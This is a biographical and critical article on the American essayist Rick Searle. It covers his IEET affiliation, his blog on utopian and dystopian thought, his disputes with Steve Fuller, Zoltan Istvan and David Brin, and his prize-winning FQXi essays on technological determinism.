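# Rick Searle: his career as a writer on technology, utopia and machine ethics

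## Who Rick Searle is and what is known of his career

Rick Searle is an American essayist who writes about technology, politics and the history of imagined utopias. His name appears on his blog, Utopia or Dystopia, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in the prize lists of a foundation for basic physics, and on the title page of an academic book about machine ethics, the study of how machines that act on their own should behave. The host of the philosophy podcast Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) interviewed him in October 2016 and introduced him as an author living in Pennsylvania and "a prolific writer and commentator on all things technological."

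Most of his work that can be firmly dated falls within a few years. In 2014 he was among the winners of an essay contest run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic questions in physics. He and Jeffrey White then edited a book on machine ethics, *Rethinking machine ethics in the age of ubiquitous technology* (White and Searle, 2015). In July 2016 he published an article on the internet and democracy, *Algorithms Versus Hive Minds* (Searle, 2016). FQXi's *Essay Competition Winners* also lists a third prize for his essay "From Athena to AI," which he turned into a book chapter of the same name (Searle, 2018).

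### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Searle has written for the IEET, among other bodies, and gave it as his affiliation in his 2016 article. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James J. Hughes founded the IEET in 2004 as a nonprofit think tank in the United States, according to its *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024). It studies how new technologies affect individuals and societies and tries to influence policy on those technologies.

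The institute has roots in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Rickles (2016), a philosopher at the University of Sydney whose chapter appears next to one of Searle's in an FQXi volume, takes transhumanism to be mainly about transcending the body. He asks what good that would do if human nature remained as greedy and short-sighted as before.

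Discussions of transhumanism often bring in the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A person can hold either idea without the other, for example by wanting longer lives and better memories for everyone while expecting no sudden break in history. The IEET includes how much "accelerating change" to expect among the questions it exists to debate, but it predicts that healthy lifespans will reach well beyond a century.

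The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive," meaning that technology can improve human life as long as it is safe and everyone has fair access to it. The IEET places itself between "bioconservatives," who want to forbid human enhancement, and enthusiasts who want no regulation at all. It asks how much clinical testing a genetic enhancement should go through, when parents may enhance their children, and which therapies people should buy on the market and which a universal health plan should provide as a right.

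The IEET publishes the peer-reviewed *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, formerly the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which dates from 1998 and predates the institute. The journal accepts papers on subjects that many mainstream journals avoid as too speculative or radical. The IEET also issues white papers with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and it has arranged a book series on the politics of human enhancement with De Gruyter. Its fellows have written hundreds of opinion pieces, articles and book chapters since 2004, many of which the institute has promoted on its website. Searle's essays for the IEET belong to this more popular side of its work.

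"Affiliate scholar" is the title the IEET gives to outside writers and researchers associated with it, though "scholar" can be misread as meaning a university post. The institute's research jobs are quite different. Its *2023 Progress Report & 2024 Plans* (2023) describes a full-time, 24-month fellowship at Boston for people who have recently finished a doctorate. It also announces a post whose holder would teach one or two courses a year, write journal articles and help organize a conference. Donations in 2020 made the first of these fellowships possible. Searle had named the IEET as his affiliation four years earlier, so his connection with it cannot have begun with such a post.

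An IEET affiliation therefore does not show that a writer had a salary from the institute or a doctorate, though it does not rule out either. The 2023 report does not establish whether affiliates received fees for their essays. In it, the IEET accounts for a bequest from the Otten Trust, of which roughly $434,000 had arrived, and for $800 in small donations over two years, but does not mention payments to outside writers. These figures describe the institute well after the period of Searle's dated work.

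According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, people who accept appointments at the IEET support the institute's mission but hold a wide range of views about emerging technologies, and not all of them call themselves transhumanists. A copy of an encyclopedia that anyone can edit is weak evidence, but Searle fits the description. On the introductory page of Utopia or Dystopia, a reader asked whether he knew the rationalist movement around the website LessWrong, given its transhumanist leanings. Searle answered that he had certainly heard of it and pointed the reader to the IEET, where much of his own writing also appeared. He said that most of the writers there were transhumanists and that he tried to avoid such labels himself, but added, "I am certainly sympathetic to many of their positions."

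That sympathy had limits. The host of Philosophical Disquisitions invited him specifically to talk about the darker side of transhumanist philosophy. Searle discussed what disturbed him about Zoltan Istvan, author of *The Transhumanist Wager*; Steve Fuller, author of *Humanity 2.0*; and the neoreactionaries, a group of anti-democratic writers with admirers in Silicon Valley. An essay by Fuller had already caused a good deal of controversy on the IEET's site, so the institute evidently published people Searle criticized as well as Searle himself.

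### Education, occupation and appointment

Searle says little about his training in the notes attached to his work. The introductory page of his blog, Utopia or Dystopia, explains the blog's purpose at some length but lists no degree, employer or appointment. His chapter in the 2016 FQXi volume gives his name without an institution, whereas Rickles lists a university department in the chapter before it.

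*How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* (2016), edited by Aguirre, Foster and Merali, describes its contributors' backgrounds only as a group. Some were academic researchers in physics, cosmology and philosophy. Others worked, or had once worked, in genetics, mathematical modeling, software engineering, audio and video production, business or science education. The editors do not match these fields to names, so assigning one to Searle would be a guess.

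His success in the contest does not show whether or where he studied. FQXi opened it to everyone, from professional researchers to members of the public, and the 155 entries in 2014 came from inside and outside universities. His place among the 14 essays in the book is evidence that judges and fellow entrants liked what he wrote.

Searle describes himself as a "Writer and Educator" in his profile on the social network Bluesky, as copied on a mirror site. "Educator" could mean anything from a university lecturer to an evening-class teacher, so the profile does not establish what job he holds. In an admiring comment on the blog, a reader who signs as Ellie calls him a professor. This is weak evidence of academic rank, since Ellie names no college and Searle does not use the title on that page.

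His reading is better documented. In the FQXi forum, where he discussed his 2014 essay with Luca and other entrants, Searle said that he had cut a long section on Al-Farabi, the medieval Islamic philosopher who wrote about the ideal city, to shorten the essay. He told another entrant that he had long been interested in Albert Einstein, Judah Magnes and Hannah Arendt as Jewish thinkers who wanted a homeland in a state shared with Arabs. On his blog he described an interest in the utopian ideas of Spanish clergy in the New World, which he had only recently come across.

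Such interests would suit a teacher of history or politics or a well-read amateur, so they do not establish that Searle has a degree in either subject. His profile page at the IEET, which Philosophical Disquisitions linked to in 2016, is the natural place to check.

Searle's connection with the IEET is much better documented than his schooling, at least for 2016. In his July article that year, he gave his affiliation as the "Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technology" [sic] in Willington, Connecticut. The article's bibliographic entry names the institute but gives no title for Searle. The IEET uses Willington for its contact address, so the affiliation doesn't show that Searle worked in the town, and three months later the podcast host placed him in Pennsylvania.

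By October 2016, Searle had a published affiliation and a profile page. In the online discussion of "From Athena to AI," in a comment signed Rick, he told a reader named Laurence that he was honored to have him read "my reflections at the IEET." The comment is undated but belongs to the contest that preceded the 2018 chapter.

None of this establishes when he was appointed. The FQXi volume lists no affiliation for him, but that is weak evidence that he joined the institute between that book and the July article. The chapter grew out of a 2014 essay, the editors dated their preface 2015, and an author can omit an affiliation for many reasons.

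His present status is just as uncertain. The IEET's December 2023 report mentions neither Searle nor affiliate scholars, but it does not list everyone attached to the institute. It refers to fifteen fellows without naming them all, and most of its account of the year concerns postdoctoral posts, publications, conferences and a dissertation award. By then the institute had built its main programs around universities in Boston and Turin. As an outside essayist, Searle could still have been affiliated with it, or could have left years before.

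### Other people of the same name

When an entrant in the FQXi forum mentioned the British cartoonist Ronald Searle, Rick Searle replied that the name was difficult to live up to, given both Ronald and the philosopher John Searle. He joked that he hoped to share some of their "good genes." Readers are more likely to confuse him with other people named Rick or Richard Searle who have written or spoken about subjects close to his.

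The library catalog entry for the book by White and Searle lists him as "Searle, Rick, 1972-," which distinguishes him from a Canadian Rick Searle who is two decades older. The Canadian prepared *Population Growth, Resource Consumption, and the Environment*, a 1995 book that grew out of an international meeting two years earlier. East Carolina University's library catalogs it under D. Richard Searle, born in 1951. The publisher's page for Searle and Coward's book describes Searle as a science writer who teaches geography at the University of Victoria. ABC BookWorld lists the book together with *Phantom Parks*, his 2000 book about the struggle to save Canada's national parks.

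Databases can list the two men as one author. EconBiz, a catalog of economics literature, links its entry for Searle's 2016 article to other works under the same name. One is the 2015 machine ethics book, and two more date from 1994 and 1995, when the essayist was in his early twenties. The 1995 work is probably the Canadian's population book, which has the same year and the same form of the name. The 1994 work is listed without a title, and there is no good reason to credit it to the essayist.

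A more recent namesake is easier to confuse with the essayist because he works in artificial intelligence. *Richard Searle*, a Cyber Conference speaker page for a 2024 event in Melbourne, lists Dr. Richard Searle as Chief AI Officer of Fortanix, a data security company. He holds a doctorate in business administration from Henley Business School and researches AI security and the use of AI in national security. The essayist has written on autonomous weapons, so a search for "Searle" and "AI" can easily bring up both men. Nothing on the speaker page connects the Fortanix executive with the IEET, the blog or the FQXi essays, so his doctorate should not be attributed to the essayist.

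## The blog Utopia or Dystopia and the essays for the IEET

Searle's blog is about what he calls the utopian-dystopian tradition, the long history of imagined paradises and catastrophes and of attempts to realize them. On the introductory page of Utopia or Dystopia, he says he wants to use that tradition to understand present-day political ideologies and trends. His reason is that utopian and dystopian writers imagined artificial intelligence and genetic engineering long before anyone had to live with them, and were among the first to ask what such inventions would mean for society as well as for philosophy. In his view, people already borrow from these writers without noticing, for example when they call intrusive surveillance "Big Brother."

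Searle does not write as an advocate of utopia. When a reader asked him whether people could work toward one or whether it was only a dream, he replied that he had started the blog to settle that question and had not managed to, though he now understood better why he was uncertain.

The blog was running by December 29, 2011, when he posted about *What Technology Wants*, a book by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He later told a reader that he was writing two books, one on utopia and a companion on dystopia, while working full time. He hoped to finish the second by spring 2013, but neither is among his known publications.

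The essays described below date from 2012 to 2016. Searle's Bluesky profile still named the blog (Searle, 2025), but it is not clear whether he was adding to it then, whether he still posts there in 2026, or which years were the busiest. An administrator at the Massachusetts College of Liberal Arts wrote that he and several colleagues planned to read Searle's posts on European visions of utopia in the age of discovery.

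Much of the blog's material also appeared on the IEET's site, and arguments sometimes moved between the two. In March 2014, a critic attacked one of his essays at the IEET, Searle answered on the blog, and the critic followed him there. There is no firm evidence that any other magazine or site carried his essays.

### Koestler, Kurzweil and the pace of progress

*Koestler, Kurzweil, Wakefulness*, posted on Utopia or Dystopia in April 2012, is a good example of how Searle builds an essay. He starts from an older book, *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), a history of science by Arthur Koestler, who also wrote the anti-Stalinist novel *Darkness at Noon*. Searle then uses the book to judge a contemporary movement, the believers in the singularity, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

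Searle takes from Koestler the idea that science began as a spiritual search. Pythagoras pictured the universe as a mathematical model, and Kepler and Newton hoped to uncover the mind of God. Koestler also denied that knowledge grows steadily, because the world knew less mathematics in 1500 than in the time of Archimedes, and long periods passed in which little of interest happened. Knowledge did grow over thousands of years, but Koestler, writing after the Second World War, saw no matching moral progress. The periods of greatest technical advance were also those of greatest cruelty, and he thought technical power held by morally immature people was humanity's greatest danger.

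Kurzweil's forecast rests on exponential growth. A quantity that keeps doubling looks almost flat for a long time and then shoots up, as when lilies cover little of a pond until the last few doublings fill it. Kurzweil expects that if computing power grows this way, machines will match human intelligence and then quickly exceed it, and people will escape death by uploading their minds.

Searle thinks Kurzweil and his followers resemble Koestler's mystic-scientists, because they pursue religious goals through computer science and genetics. The comparison is partly a compliment, since he calls Kurzweil a genius and says it would be a colossal mistake to dismiss the movement as a bunch of cranks. But he also calls the singularity "the mother of all utopias," and he treats its followers' insistence that they are not utopians as the best sign that they are. This argument is poor because it leaves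 them no way to deny the charge.

His other objections are better. If progress can stall for centuries, nobody can count on Kurzweil's curve continuing, and in 2012 Searle saw mounting evidence that scientific discovery had already plateaued. He also asks why anyone would rush toward something inevitable, and answers that Kurzweil's followers are terrified of death and would put humanity at risk to avoid their own. He adds that rapid change has a bad record, citing Iron Age warfare, the religious wars that followed the printing press, and the total war that followed the Industrial Revolution. Yet Kurzweil opposes regulating technology, which leaves citizens without a say in the world they and their children will live in. Searle admits that he has no idea how a society might choose its technologies reflectively. He concludes only that there is still time to think before humanity crosses dangerous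 thresholds.

These points partly conflict, since a plateau in discovery would make the singularity less likely but would also make the dangers of rapid change less pressing. The plateau claim looks much weaker now, given how far AI has come since 2012. Fear of death may explain why people want the singularity, but it does not show that they are wrong to expect it. Three examples of war following new technology cannot show that the technology caused the wars.

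Searle refined his position in the comments. A reader, James Cross, pointed out that people slide into technologies without seeing where they lead, and that nobody who saw the first automobiles foresaw urban sprawl, global warming or the politics of oil. Searle agreed, and said this fitted Koestler's warning about sleepwalking much better than his own essay did. Another reader thought the singularity was more or less inevitable in this century or the next. Searle answered that this view overlooked how hard people such as Kurzweil were working to bring it about, and discouraged attempts to shape the outcome around humanistic values. This is his basic objection to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and that society must follow it.

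He had a related objection to Kelly's view that people can control technology only through individual choice. Kelly's own example of successful control is the Amish, who decide as a community. Searle wanted to know whether a democracy could do something similar, especially for technologies that would change people themselves, such as genetic engineering of children before birth. He thought it might be possible but was "pretty pessimistic" about whether it would work.

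Searle was less skeptical of machine intelligence itself than the essay suggests. When a reader said that the human mind was more than computation, Searle agreed that parents, friends and culture shape it in complex ways, but he did not think it impossible in theory to reproduce that complexity in another material. He found the singularity movement's dates, 2030 to 2045, far too optimistic.

Searle returned to AI in *The one percent discovers transhumanism* (2016), a Utopia or Dystopia post about that year's World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. He reported that nobody on the AI panel took Kurzweil's dates seriously, but everyone expected AI to disrupt work. Panelists thought middle-income jobs involving routine information work would go first, while cleaners, nurses and highly creative people would be safer. Searle himself feared that openly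 racist politics might return if a white middle class was caught between cheap immigrant labor and efficient robots.

Searle worried most about who would be in charge. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook described efforts to drown out extremist pages with friendly messages while sharing the stage with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, whom Searle calls a repressive autocrat. Searle saw the potential for a new form of power that voters could not hold to account. He was glad that elites had begun to discuss these changes but thought it would be a mistake to let them control the response. The post predates today's AI systems by years, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks of them now.

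### His position on transhumanism

Searle avoids calling himself a transhumanist, but he has said he sympathizes with many transhumanist positions, including the view that people have always enhanced themselves. His Utopia or Dystopia post *On the Space Between the Human and the Post-Human* opens by describing how early humans went beyond their biology through fire, drugs, ritual, music and above all language. In a review of the philosopher David Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, he doubted that humanity could, or even should, stay essentially unchanged for thousands of years. He objects to transhumanists who would sacrifice other people to reach their goals.

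He made that case against Steve Fuller, a philosopher who studies knowledge as a social product, in the Utopia or Dystopia post *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0*. In his book *Humanity 2.0*, Fuller suggests that discussing extreme technologies in public can inoculate people, so that they later accept milder ones. Searle objects that this turns democratic debate into a public relations campaign. He is more alarmed by Fuller's interest in eugenics, which Fuller considers relevant to human enhancement because it treats people as means of producing benefits rather than as ends in themselves. Searle also accuses him of wanting to rehabilitate the Nazis. The evidence for this is weaker, because the passage he quotes, about how the image of Nazi Germany may change as witnesses die, could be a forecast rather than a recommendation.

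Searle traces these views to theodicy, the attempt to justify evil as part of a greater plan. Any amount of suffering can look like a step toward something better when seen from far enough away, so someone who treats history as the birth pangs of a new god can excuse anything that happens in it. Scientists have to take this distant view, he argues, but nobody can make moral judgments from it, because the universe is indifferent to good and evil.

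Fuller then published several essays on the IEET's site, which Searle read as a call for a revolutionary vanguard to force technological change, violently if necessary. *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, on Utopia or Dystopia, compared this program with the Soviet Union under Stalin. The Soviets knew what to build because other countries had already industrialized, and they faced a nobility and clergy who opposed them. Searle saw neither condition in biotechnology or AI, where no country was far enough ahead for others to copy and opinions did not divide neatly by class or religion. He did not expect Fuller's arguments to start a mass movement, but he feared they would attract "sadists and kooks."

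According to the host of Philosophical Disquisitions, Fuller said he had used irony in the most controversial of these essays to make a point about the transhumanist worldview. That may answer Searle's complaint about the essay, but not his objections to the book. Roden also wrote against Fuller's essay.

Searle was kinder to a later book, *The Proactionary Imperative*, which Fuller wrote with Veronika Lipińska, calling it the most articulate and morally anchored of Fuller's works that he had read. Fuller and Lipińska want society to take calculated risks with technology and to honor people who volunteer for medical experiments much as it honors soldiers. Searle replied that if weak rules on human experiments sped up medicine, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is suggestive at best, since those countries differed from richer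 ones in many other ways. But he was right that Fuller and Lipińska needed to prove that looser rules would bring faster progress.

He found a similar disregard for individuals in Zoltan Istvan, whose politics draw more on the radical individualism of the novelist Ayn Rand. Jethro Knights, the hero of Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager*, wants power over everything and everyone. In the story, transhumanists destroy the Vatican, the Kaaba in Mecca and the Forbidden City in Beijing. Searle wrote "Betting Against the Transhumanist Wager" in answer to several IEET reviewers who had praised the book.

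Searle's main argument starts from Istvan's own First Law of Transhumanism, which requires transhumanists to protect their own existence above all else. Research into longer life depends on money and public support. Searle argued that Istvan had put that support at risk by threatening nearly every community on earth, and so had probably shortened his readers' lives. Searle also worried that people interested in transhumanism in countries such as Saudi Arabia might now have to burn their books to protect their families.

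Searle thinks Fuller and Istvan both mistakenly treat technology as hardware, and so judge people as they would a phone, by how well they perform. He counts law, religion and the Golden Rule as technologies too, because people use them to guide how they treat each other. He adds that good schools, nutrition and loving homes have done more for human intelligence than any intervention in the brain, and that public health measures account for most of the gain in lifespan. He therefore wants "techno-progressives," the wing of the movement he prefers, to work on near-term goals that religious people can share. Slow progress would also give society time to adjust.

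A hero's opinions are not always the author's, and this weakens the essay. Searle concedes that he does not know where Knights and Istvan disagree, or whether a formula in the novel for eliminating unproductive people is Knights's own or his enemies' propaganda. Searle himself says in the essay on Fuller that people hold philosophers responsible for their ideas in a way they do not hold artists. His defense is that Istvan had presented the novel as an expression of transhumanist thought.

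Istvan had a chance to respond directly when the London Futurists, a discussion group, invited him and Searle to an online panel about the novel on October 20, 2013, along with the futurists Giulio Prisco and Chris T. Armstrong. Searle announced the panel on Utopia or Dystopia before it took place, so his post does not record what Istvan said.

### Privacy and the dispute with David Brin

The science fiction writer David Brin wrote the most hostile reply to Searle after "Cracks in the Cult of Radical Transparency," a 2014 essay against the idea that people will become more honest, and governments more accountable, if everyone shares everything. Kelly had written that technology "wants to be watched" and that nobody could stop the tracking. Searle answered on Utopia or Dystopia that technology does not want anything, and that companies and security agencies push it toward tracking because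 they want to track people.

He doubted that making everyone equally visible would help. Suppose a tracking system detects that he has skipped breakfast and is about to pass a doughnut shop, and sends him an offer. The shop has paid to know his weaknesses, but it will never send him anything that might put him off doughnuts. He gets no offer from a fruit seller down the street who has not paid for the service. Searle thought the danger was greater in authoritarian countries, where companies and the state could work together.

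Brin objected at the IEET. In his book *The Transparent Society*, he had argued that surveillance would become too cheap for laws to stop, so citizens should insist on watching the powerful in return. Searle replied on Utopia or Dystopia in *Privacy Strikes Back, Dave Eggers’ The Circle* (2014), which also discusses Eggers's novel about a company that wants to abolish privacy. Searle argued that a woman stalked by a former boyfriend gains little from being able to watch him back, and needs the law to make him stop. Police have always been physically able to search homes, and they could tap phones soon after the telephone was invented, yet American law limits both. Officials will find ways around new limits too, but Searle thought that giving up on limits for that reason was like refusing to clean a house because it will get dirty again.

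In the comments, Brin called Searle "a very very shallow thinker" and challenged him to describe a law that officials could not evade. He said that when the United States shut down the Total Information Awareness surveillance program in 2003, the work moved to the National Security Agency. He predicted that cameras would shrink until nobody could see them, and that ordinary people would obey a ban on watching while officials and the rich ignored it. The only way to enforce such a ban, he argued, would be to put supervisors acting for citizens inside governments and companies, which was his own proposal.

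This last point is strong, and Searle did not answer it in the exchange. He had already accepted part of it, writing that abuses had to be exposed before anyone could restrict them. But Brin did not explain how watching the watchers would help the woman in Searle's example, and by saying that supervision could make privacy laws enforceable, he allowed that such laws might be useful. Their views were closer than their tone suggested. Searle accused Brin of bullying him and threatening to sue, which Brin denied, and then pointed readers to the IEET thread to judge for themselves.

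## Two prize-winning essays for the Foundational Questions Institute

In 2014 Searle took his case against technological determinism to a new audience by entering FQXi's annual essay contest. Many of the other entrants wrote about physics, and he told one of them that he was not a proper physicist. He won a third prize that year and another in 2017, and Springer published both essays as book chapters.

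### How the contests work and what he won

Anyone may enter FQXi's essay contests, and FQXi awards up to twenty prizes in each. According to the 2014 rules, as copied by the blog African Prospects (2014), FQXi posted each essay with its author's name and biography and invited the public to discuss it. FQXi members and approved entrants received codes to rate the essays. Highly rated essays entered a pool of finalists, and a panel of judges then helped choose the winners. Relevance to the question counted for one third of the judging and interest for two thirds, according to *Essay contest*, a mailing-list message (Sandberg, 2014).

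Searle's *The Cartography of the Future* reached the finalists' pool with a high community score. That score is weak evidence of quality, because entrants rated their rivals' essays and knew who had written them. Searle ended many of his comments by asking for a grade, and one participant complained that self-interest seemed to be driving the ratings. The judges' decision is stronger evidence. In its later contest rules, FQXi (2025) keeps authors anonymous until it announces the winners.

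Searle won a third prize in both 2014 and 2017, as did the philosopher Rickles. Only nine essays placed third or higher each year. In 2014, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder won first prize, two essays took second and six took third. Searle gave the number of entries that year as about 140, slightly below FQXi's own count. In 2017, FQXi gave three first prizes, no second prizes and six third prizes, from more than 150 submissions.

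There is no firm evidence that Searle entered or won in any other year. Vladimir, the entrant who brought up Ronald Searle in the 2014 forum, thought he had also done so "in years past," which may mean Rick Searle had entered before. But Vladimir was unsure of his memory, and people could comment without entering.

### The argument for recovering utopia

The 2014 question was "How should humanity steer the future?" FQXi ran the contest with the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, as Galef (2014) noted in the institute's *November 2014 Newsletter*. In their introduction to the resulting book, Aguirre and colleagues wrote that dystopias were common in books and films while hopeful visions were rare, and that they wanted to correct the imbalance.

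In "The Cartography of the Future: Recovering Utopia for the 21st Century," Searle tries to restore Utopia to the map of the world, which Oscar Wilde thought was not worth a glance without it. He begins with what utopias once did for reformers. Thomas More used his to criticize early capitalism and militarism, Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* helped inspire modern science, and some small American communities tried out racial and sexual equality while slavery was still legal around them. Searle also credits Plato's ideal city with freeing slaves, which is doubtful because scholars disagree about whether that city has slaves.

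For most of this history, a utopia was a place that matched human values better than the author's own society did. It could lie in the past or across the sea. Searle thinks this changed in the 19th century, when industry made people expect the future to differ greatly from the past. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) put the perfect society a century ahead and made it depend on technical progress. Meanwhile, the success of physics encouraged people to believe that history also followed laws. Searle's model for this belief is an intellect imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which would know every force and the position of every particle, and so could calculate the whole future.

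Searle blames this belief for the worst crimes committed in the name of utopia. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that utopian thinking leads to tyranny, and Searle agrees with him about Nazism and Stalinism, whose followers thought they knew where history was going and forced people to conform. But he thinks Popper was wrong to find the same fault in Plato and the rest of the utopian tradition. The essay depends on this distinction, because without it any attempt to revive utopian thinking would seem to invite the same disasters.

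He then turns to the form of determinism he considers most important today, the belief that technology will keep improving life if people leave it alone. He takes on the optimistic version because he thinks it is the stronger one. He concedes that by any measure he can think of, including lifespan, child deaths, income and violence, people are far better off than before the Industrial Revolution.

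Searle objects that this record is too short to support a law. Industrial civilization is a little over two centuries old, and even the whole period since the first farms covers only 5 to 10 percent of the history of the species. Luck also played a considerable part, since the world came close to nuclear war more than once. Nobody has seen another technological civilization, so nobody knows how long one usually lasts. Searle does not conclude that collapse is coming, and he criticizes *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, a novel in which humanity rebuilds itself only to destroy itself again, for being as deterministic as any optimist's forecast.

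The essay's most original claim is that people now have more choice about technology than their ancestors had. Poor societies could hardly refuse industry, whatever its dangers, because it offered an escape from hunger and early death. Rich societies no longer face that pressure and can consider which technologies they want. Searle thought they were choosing badly. He saw computing power going into mass surveillance and ultra-fast financial trading, and he expected AI and robotics to weaken the link between better technology and a prosperous middle class. The argument is plausible for each rich country on its own but weaker where these countries compete, and Searle himself names military rivalry as one of the forces driving technological development.

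Searle seems to have revised the essay only lightly for the 2016 book. In 2014, Peter, another entrant, quoted him as warning against "simply letting the evolution of technology continue." In the book, "evolution" has become "development," a better word for something people are supposed to control.

### Small experiments and piecemeal engineering

Searle wants to use utopia in two ways. As an idea, it gives people a standard for judging their own society, even if they never reach it. As a practice, it means building small communities that try out new ways of living, so that the wider society can adopt what works.

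He connects the second purpose with what Popper called "piecemeal social engineering," which changes one institution at a time, looks for unwanted results, and corrects mistakes while they are still small. Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Searle combines the two. The small community may redesign everything, and the large society borrows from it bit by bit. This limits the damage a bad blueprint can do, which was one of Popper's main worries.

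It is a weaker answer to another objection, which Popper made in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that when planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result. An entrant named Tom recommended the book to Searle, who put it on his reading list. Searle's best answer would be to run many communities with different combinations of rules, and he does call for much greater variety. He complains that the people then interested in such experiments were mostly on the political right and covered too narrow a range of ideas.

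The physicist Tejinder Singh, who also won a third prize, asked what practical steps Searle had in mind. Searle replied on the forum with a passage he had cut to meet the length limit. In it he asks for a research and development budget for social innovation, because most social problems come from political and economic organization as much as from technology. He suggests building self-sufficient cities in deserts or the Arctic, and communities with unusual forms of government. He admits that governments short of money would probably call the idea utopian in the bad sense, and his only answer is that people should support what they find smart and good. As a cheaper first step, he proposes that schools use games and simulations to teach students how the parts of a society affect each other, and says universities could bring specialists together to design a utopia.

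Searle expects almost all the experiments to fail and says that "their failure is almost the point," because a failed community shows others what to avoid and trains leaders. He thinks politicians would be wiser if they had first had the chance to "crash a whole (if very small) society" instead of damaging a large one, where later generations suffer from their mistakes.

This is the most uncomfortable part of the plan, because people would be living in the society when it collapsed. On his blog, Searle had attacked transhumanists who would sacrifice others for progress. He could reply that residents would choose to move in, but their children would not have had that choice. He also does not say who would compensate families for lost homes and savings.

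### Objections from other entrants

Mike, another entrant, wanted to know how a successful community's results would spread to the society around it, and whether anyone had tried this before. Searle answered with the example of a new community whose founders could design its energy, work and justice systems from scratch, without old equipment or institutions that profit from the status quo. The community might have almost no carbon footprint and a 35-hour working week. It might replace most prison sentences with confinement in the community and justice aimed at reconciliation, and its elementary schools might stop separating art from science. People could then argue about a real place instead of their ideologies.

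If such a town ran well on almost no carbon, it would show that modern life is possible without fossil fuels. But it wouldn't show how an old city could replace the buildings, power plants and jobs it already has, because a town built from scratch doesn't face that problem.

The shorter working week is easier to copy, since a government or a single employer can introduce it. France introduced one by law years before Searle wrote, and people still argue about the results, so a real example may not settle a dispute as well as he hoped. The justice system would be the hardest part to judge. People who volunteer for an experimental town are unlikely to resemble the prison population of a large country, so a low crime rate there would be poor evidence that its methods would work elsewhere.

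Searle therefore explained what the wider society might learn, but said little about how it would come to act on the lesson. Robert, another entrant, gave a better precedent than Searle's, pointing out that experiments in the free cities of Europe had produced modern democracy and capitalism. Those cities could influence their neighbors through wealth and trade, which a small desert settlement might lack.

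John Merryman worried that people tend to confuse ideals with absolutes. If they strip away the messy parts of a society in pursuit of an ideal, they may forget why those parts were there, and power then becomes centralized. Searle had already told him that he did not expect utopia to solve humanity's problems, and that he valued experiments partly because global industrial society lacked diversity. He described himself to another reader as "a utopian with a lower case u." In the passage he had cut, he called for utopians to be aware of the limits of their knowledge. These intentions are sensible, but founders of strict communities have often started with good ones too. The stronger safeguard in his plan is that there would be many communities and people could leave them.

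Lawrence, a more pessimistic entrant, argued that utopias fail because people change their behavior in unpredicted ways once a scheme takes effect. He compared this with economic theories, which can stop working when governments act on them. He also doubted that political leaders exist to solve problems. Searle answered the second point well by citing the Clean Air Act and the laws on child labor and food, but he did not really answer the first. Small trials would reveal some unexpected behavior before a whole country adopted a policy, but people who know they are in a closely watched experiment may not behave as they normally would.

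George Gantz, who won a fourth prize, asked whether Searle was attacking a view that had already lost its influence. Gantz said that physics had moved beyond Newton's clockwork universe and that the public had grown tired of technology's promises. Searle accepted both points but replied that determinists still owned and ran some of the richest companies in the world. This is a fair defense, because a belief held by few people can matter a great deal if those people are powerful enough.

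The computer scientist Tommaso Bolognesi objected to a different part of the essay, where Searle takes seriously the science writer Lee Billings's suggestion that rapid technological growth may be a brief exception in history. Bolognesi expected complexity to keep growing somewhere in an expanding universe. Searle answered that humanity is the only example anyone has, and that growth at industrial rates would soon require enormous amounts of energy. Bolognesi conceded that a plateau might come but thought it would look tiny on a cosmic scale. He also remarked that Searle gave more of the essay to other people's opinions than to his own, which is true of its first half.

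Luca criticized the essay from the opposite side. He recalled the philosopher Theodor Adorno's complaint that piecemeal reformers cannot see far, because they think in the terms of the society they want to change. On this view, Searle should have been more utopian and relied less on Popper. Searle liked Luca's related thought that the meaning of the past changes as people act on it, but he did not address Adorno's complaint.

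The economist Robin Hanson doubted the contest's premise. His entry, "Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly," won a special commendation, and he announced it in *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Searle's conclusion is more hopeful but still modest. He writes that we can influence the future but not wholly shape it, and that steering starts with rediscovering that human hands are on the wheel.

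### What he made of the other entries

After the contest, Searle used Utopia or Dystopia to review several competing essays. He found that the entries shared one theme, that the 21st century would determine humanity's success or failure. His favorite was by Jens Niemeyer, who proposed a store of human knowledge that survivors of a global disaster could read without computers or electricity. Searle thought digital storage had made losing information more likely, since a person can now lose a lifetime of photographs by dropping a phone.

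He also praised Robert de Neufville, who argued that avoiding catastrophe is harder politically than technically, because everyone benefits from a safer future but each person would rather someone else paid for it. He was more critical of Benjamin Pope's essay on institutions that last centuries. Pope had left out cities, which often outlive the states that rule them, and Searle thought he was too quick to see religion as an obstacle to human flourishing.

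Searle reacted most strongly to Roger Schlafly, who described a universe that splits at every decision, so that a person who steps back from a cliff also jumps off it in another branch, and no choice makes any difference. Searle at first found this "morally absurd and even obscene," then decided that Schlafly must be writing satire in the manner of Jonathan Swift. He argued that people remain responsible for their decisions in this universe, whatever physicists conclude about others. He mentioned his own essay only in the last paragraph, where he joked that its subject was predictable.

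### "From Athena to AI"

For 2017, FQXi asked how mindless mathematical laws can give rise to aims and intention. A physicist can describe a falling stone without supposing that it wants to reach the ground, yet people and animals, which are made of the same kinds of matter, do want things. *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?* challenged the terms of the question, pointing out that physicists have rarely found it useful to explain things by their purpose, and that words such as "aims" and "intention" already bring in consciousness and the unsolved problem of how mind relates to body.

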